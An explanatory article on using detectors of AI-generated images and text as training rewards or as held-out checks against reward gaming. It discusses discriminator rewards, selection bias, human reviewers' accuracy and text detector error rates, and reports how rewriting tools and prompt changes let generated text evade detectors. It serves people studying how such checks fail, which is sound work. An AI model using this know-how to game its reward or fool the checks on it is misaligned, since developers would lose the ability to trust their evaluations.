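Mao and colleagues made the reference images in these experiments with Qwen-Image, another image generator, producing eight for each prompt. The discriminator therefore learned to tell Stable Diffusion 3's images from Qwen-Image's, and a generator that fooled it perfectly would produce images like Qwen-Image's. A good forensic detector should flag both sets as machine-made. The discriminator does not penalize flaws that are common in Qwen-Image's images, because it learns to treat them as features of good images.

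A discriminator's score for "real" means only that an image resembles the chosen references. In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, and the generator learned to draw anime. When they used science-fiction pictures, it learned that style instead.

Some of the improvement may therefore come from imitating a stronger generator. With the DINOv2 classifier, accuracy on requested text rose from 0.59 to 0.69 and the GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.69, although neither was part of the reward. Imitation alone doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the adversarial method won over 70% of comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning on reference images, on both quality and aesthetics. But a developer without a better generator to copy might see smaller gains.

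Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDMD*, used the same collection of images and captions to train an image generator that needs only two or four denoising steps instead of several dozen. An earlier method, DMD2, used a discriminator in distillation, which trains a fast model to imitate a slow one. Wang and colleagues turned that discriminator's score into a GRPO reward and applied it to the partly denoised images as well as the final one. Because the scores were unreliable at first, they began by training mostly on the distillation objective and brought in the full GRPO updates later.

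With the discriminator alone, the paper's four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 84.06 on DPG-Bench, which tests how well images match detailed prompts. DMD2 scored 82.38 with four steps, and the original model scored 84.55 with 40. Training on two fixed rewards as well, HPS and CLIPScore, raised the four-step version's score to 84.65. These results support the discriminator as a useful training signal, but not as a full replacement for other rewards.

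### A moving constraint on training

An updated discriminator constrains the generator by penalizing outputs that become more common than they are in the reference, and the penalty changes as the generator finds new ways to raise its reward. This partly answers the fourth premise, because a detector used in training can remain useful if it keeps learning. The music and image studies both found that such a constraint reduced the harm done by a fixed reward.

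The score from a discriminator that is updated during training can't serve as outside evidence that training went well. The generator was trained to raise that score, and scores from different stages come from different versions of the discriminator. A rise from 0.4 to 0.6 could mean that the outputs improved or that the latest update made the discriminator worse. A score of 0.5 on every output is also ambiguous, because a discriminator gives that score both at the theoretical optimum of training and when it has learned nothing.

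The rules for updating the discriminator make its score even less informative. In GAPT, an average reward above 1.0 triggers an update that trains the discriminator to give lower rewards, so the average tends to stay near 1.0. A developer could tell from a steady reward that the update rule was working, but not whether the music was good.

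## Keeping a detector as a held-out check

A developer who trains on a detector's score, whether the detector is frozen or updated, needs other evidence that training went well. One option is to keep a second detector out of training altogether. This is harder than it sounds, because the second detector's score can still influence the generator through the developer's decisions.

### How selection uses up a detector

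Strictly, a detector is held out only if nothing about the final generator depends on its scores. That rules out training on the scores, using them to choose a checkpoint (a copy of the generator saved during training), tuning the learning rate, KL penalty or reward weights to improve them, and stopping a run when they look good. A developer who tries five detectors and reports only the most favourable one is also selecting for a good score.

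Suppose a developer saves 16 equally good checkpoints and picks the one with the highest average "real" score from a detector. The scores are out of 100, and each has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen checkpoint's score is about 3.5 points too high on average. That is enough to hide the drops of 2.1 and 3.4 points in Effort's scores for FLUX.1-dev after preference training.

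Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new images removes part of the error. If all the noise comes from the sample of images, the 3.5 points disappear on average. If half of the noise variance comes from a lasting quirk of the checkpoint, such as a colour balance that improves its detector score, about 1.8 points remain no matter how many new images the developer generates.

The strength of this selection has a simple measure. Rank the possible scores from 0 to 1. The best of $n$ independent candidates has rank $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, whereas a random candidate has density 1. The KL divergence between the two is

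$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\bigl(nu^{n-1}\bigr)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=16$ this is 1.84, in the same units as the KL penalty. The formula is exact when ties are impossible, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper bound in general. For example, if all 16 checkpoints always scored the same, picking the best would change nothing and the true divergence would be zero.

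A divergence of $K$ can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations, or 3.8 points here, so the 3.5 points in the example are close to the maximum for selection of this strength. The error grows slowly with the number of candidates. The chosen checkpoint looks 2.1 points too good when selected from 4 and 5.0 points too good when selected from 100.

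### Comparing a generator with its earlier self

A fixed threshold, such as treating any image that scores above 0.5 as machine-made, is a poor basis for judging a training run. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detection methods on 2.6 million images from 291 generators. The best method was right 75.0% of the time and the worst 37.5%, and none worked well everywhere.

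Thresholds for text don't transfer either. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) calculated the threshold at which each detector best separated human from generated passages. For the commercial detector Pangram, that threshold was 0.002 on restaurant reviews and 1.0 on novels.

The same generator before reward training makes a better baseline, because most of what the detector responds to is then the same on both sides. A developer can make the comparison in six steps:

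1. Fix a set of prompts before training starts. Generate outputs from the starting model and from each later checkpoint with the same prompts and sampling settings.
2. Save every output in the same format and at the same size. For text, match the length and layout.
3. Add real images or human texts that have gone through the same processing, and score them every time.
4. Use at least two detectors that rely on different cues and different pretrained networks. Leave out any that respond mainly to the decoder's trace.
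5. Plot the reward and the detector scores against training steps. The warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while a detector's score gets worse.
6. Show people the outputs on which the reward and the detector disagree, without telling them which version made each one.

The second step takes some care. When the research group Epoch AI tested text detectors, GPT-5.5 wrote about 1.5 times the requested length, so the group cut its passages at the end of a sentence. Only that model's passages then stopped in mid-thought, which a detector might have picked up, so the group removed the last sentences of other passages as well. It also removed titles and headings. Reward training often lengthens answers, so a developer comparing checkpoints faces the same difficulty.

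The real references in step 3 reveal faults in the measurement. A frozen detector gives the same file the same score every time, so if the references' scores change, either the file processing or the detector has changed. Commercial detectors can change without notice, so Epoch AI recorded the versions available in June 2026. A developer who uses such a service should score the old and new outputs together.

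A change also has to be larger than the noise. If the change in score has a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts, the average change over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a drop of 3.4 points would be clear. This standard error accounts only for the choice of prompts. A second training run with a different random seed might not show the drop, so repeating the run is worthwhile if the budget allows.

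Step 6 misses outputs that the reward model and the detector both overrate, so reviewers should also see a random sample of other outputs. A flat detector score doesn't rule out reward gaming either, as Hong and colleagues' run with HPS showed.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose reward gaming occurs in 20% of training runs, and the detector's score worsens enough to raise a flag in 70% of those runs and 10% of the others. These rates are invented because no study covered here has measured them. A detector's published error rates for telling generated outputs from real ones can't replace them.

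Out of 100 runs, the detector flags 14 of the 20 that game their reward and 8 of the 80 that don't. A flagged run has a 64% chance of gaming (14 in 22), and an unflagged run has a 7.7% chance (6 in 78). A flag is then a good reason to pay people to look at the outputs, but a weak reason to discard the run. If the false alarm rate were 30% instead of 10%, a flagged run would have a 37% chance of gaming.

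If a second detector with the same rates and independent errors also raises a flag, the probability rises from 64% to 92%. The increase is smaller if the detectors share errors. For example, if the second detector agrees with 85% of the first one's correct flags and 50% of its false alarms, two flags give a probability of 75%, only 11 percentage points higher than one flag.

The 70% applies to one check of one checkpoint. If a developer makes a small change after each flag and checks again, up to five checks in total, a gamed generator will pass at least once 83% of the time, assuming the checks are independent and the changes don't fix the problem. Choosing the checkpoint with the best detector score from 16 gamed ones weakens the check even more. The detector flags the chosen checkpoint only if it would have flagged all 16, and the probability of that is $0.7^{16}$, or 0.3%. Neighbouring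 checkpoints share some of their noise, so the real loss would be smaller, but the check could still miss most gaming.

### What human reviewers can see

The last step of the comparison relies on people, who have become poor at recognising generated images. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an Epoch AI analysis, that US adults correctly identified images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues report in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* that more than 12,500 players of an online quiz were 62% accurate over about 287,000 judgments.

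Practice alone doesn't seem to make people much better at spotting AI-generated images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people classified images from a set of 120 deliberately difficult ones. They were right 54% of the time and improved little over repeated attempts. Training helped more in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), where a thirty-minute session raised the accuracy of 32 US intelligence analysts by 9 percentage points. Most of the gain came from real images, which the analysts recognised 14.2 points more often. Untrained reviewers may therefore mistake many real images for AI-generated ones.

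All these people judged whether an image was real. Reviewers who check for reward gaming instead compare two generated images and decide which has more flaws. A viewer may fail to identify a generated portrait because nothing in it looks wrong, and a reviewer looking for flaws in that portrait would correctly report none. People who are 54% accurate at telling whether an image is real could therefore still be good at spotting flaws.

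Seeing two images side by side should also help a little. Suppose that how fake an image looks to a viewer follows a normal distribution, with the same spread for real and generated images and means $d$ standard deviations apart. An unbiased viewer is then right with probability $\Phi(d/2)$ on single images and $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$ on pairs, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 54% on single images would become 56% on pairs, and 62% would become 67%. Any larger gain would have to come from the change of question or from better matching of the images.

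*Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images* (de Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence on pairs. In the study, 255 engineering students had five seconds to pick the generated image from a pair showing cars or buildings. They were right 73.3% of the time, and de Winter and colleagues suggest that direct comparison made the task easier. But they didn't test the same images one at a time, and the students still judged the images' origin.

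Their results also show that subject matter can easily mislead viewers. The students were right 91.3% of the time when only the generated design was futuristic, 75.8% when both designs were ordinary, and 55.4% when only the real one was futuristic. They seem to have treated a futuristic design as a sign of AI. Reviewers of a reward-trained generator could make the same mistake if training had changed its subjects, which is another reason to pair images made from the same prompt.

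None of these studies measured how well people find flaws in matched pairs. A developer can measure this by mixing in pairs with a known answer, such as an image next to a copy with an extra finger painted in. The measurement is worth repeating for each generator. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) found that people had more trouble with ChatGPT's portraits than with those from Google's Imagen 3, so reviewers who do well on one model's images may do badly on another's.

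### Error rates of text detectors

Commercial detectors identify generated text far more accurately than people identify generated images. Jabarian and Imas tested three detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020, from novels to product reviews, and on matching passages by each of four language models. Epoch AI's newer test used 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 writers, and 594 passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models wrote half of their passages from a prompt of a few words, and the other half after receiving five passages by one of the writers, whose style they imitated.

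The table gives the share of human passages each detector wrongly flagged and the share of generated passages it missed. The figures from Jabarian and Imas use a threshold of 0.5, and their ranges cover the four models.

| Detector | Jabarian and Imas: human flagged | Jabarian and Imas: AI missed | Epoch AI: human flagged | Epoch AI: plain AI missed | Epoch AI: imitation missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
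| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 4% | 0% | 18% |

Originality.ai's miss rate fell below 5% in every genre when Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each one. But they chose those thresholds on the same passages they used for the test, which is a mild form of selection. An open-source detector based on the RoBERTa language model flagged 95% of human passages as AI-generated at a threshold of 0.5, so it is useless without recalibration.

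A rate of 0% also needs a margin of error. With no errors in 1,992 passages, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. With none in 495 passages, it could be as high as 0.6%, or somewhat higher because passages by the same author are alike.

These detectors are much less reliable on disguised text. All three missed between 24% and 29% of the scientific passages that imitated an author. When Jabarian and Imas ran generated text through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites it to seem human, GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres, while Pangram's results changed little. In Epoch AI's test, changing the prompt alone raised the share missed from almost nothing to between 10% and 18%. The passages from both prompts were equally machine-made, so a developer who changed the prompts between checkpoints could mistake the drop in detections for progress.

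As with images, a text detector that already flags almost every answer can't flag many more, and its underlying scores may not show further change either. GPTZero flagged the same 0.71% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so almost none of them scored between those thresholds. A score that is usually near 0 or 1 works well for deciding whether a person wrote an essay but is too coarse to track gradual change in a generator.

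### Other uses of the same budget

Jabarian and Imas put Pangram's average price at \$0.0227 per passage, compared with \$0.0415 for Originality.ai and \$0.0569 for GPTZero. Scoring 1,000 answers at each of 16 checkpoints with Pangram would cost about \$363. Open image detectors are free apart from the computing time.

**Human ratings.** At \$20 an hour, the same \$363 buys about 18 hours of work, or about 270 comparisons if comparing two long answers takes four minutes. Using them all on one pair of models would measure the share of people who prefer the new model with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Dividing them among 16 checkpoints would leave about 17 each, too few to detect anything but a collapse in quality. Ratings are the better purchase for a final decision because they measure quality directly. A developer can use a detector throughout a training run to decide which checkpoints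 people should rate.

A **KL budget** limits the model's divergence from the starting model and requires no labels and only some extra computation. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares training under a budget of $\Delta$ with picking the best of $n=e^\Delta$ outputs, so a budget of 2.77 corresponds to the best of 16. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed on the starting model's outputs, training within that budget can inflate the average reward by at most 2.4 standard deviations of error. This limit applies even to flaws that no detector would recognise. But a budget also limits improvement and doesn't show whether gaming occurred, so it works better alongside a detector than in place of one.

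A second reward model takes about as much compute to run as a detector and is at least meant to measure quality. It is the better choice when the likely failure is a mismatch with the prompt, which most artifact detectors can't detect. For visible flaws, an artifact detector is probably better, because ArtifactReward outperformed every reward model on Hong and colleagues' image pairs and a second preference model may share the first one's errors.

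For an image generator, a sensible plan would be to keep a moderate KL penalty throughout training, run an artifact detector and a prompt-matching model at every checkpoint, and spend most of the budget on human raters. No study covered here has compared these options at equal cost.

### The case for training on the detector

A detector held back as a check doesn't improve any output. A developer who had kept ArtifactReward for inspection would have given up the gain in realism that Hong and colleagues got by training on it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* similarly says that developers can use detectors of misaligned AI systems to test remedies, or even train against the detectors, and that this is more useful the more robust the detector is.

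In the earlier figures, screening reduced the chance of a gamed run from 20% to 7.7%. Suppose that training on the detector would make gaming rarer but would also make the detector's later verdicts worthless. Training would then be the better use only if it brought the rate below 7.7%, and the developer would need another evaluator to find out whether it had.

Screening also depends on some runs turning out well. If a faulty reward leads to gaming in 95% of runs, a detector with the same error rates passes about a third of all runs, and 86% of those are gamed. Discarding runs is then expensive and doesn't work, so the developer has to change the training, for example by adding the detector to the reward.

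A developer with two detectors can use one for training and hold out the other, as Ye and colleagues did when they left Effort out of RealGen's training. If the training detector looks for visible flaws, the held-out detector should use a different pretrained network but also look for visible flaws, since a forensic detector might miss them.
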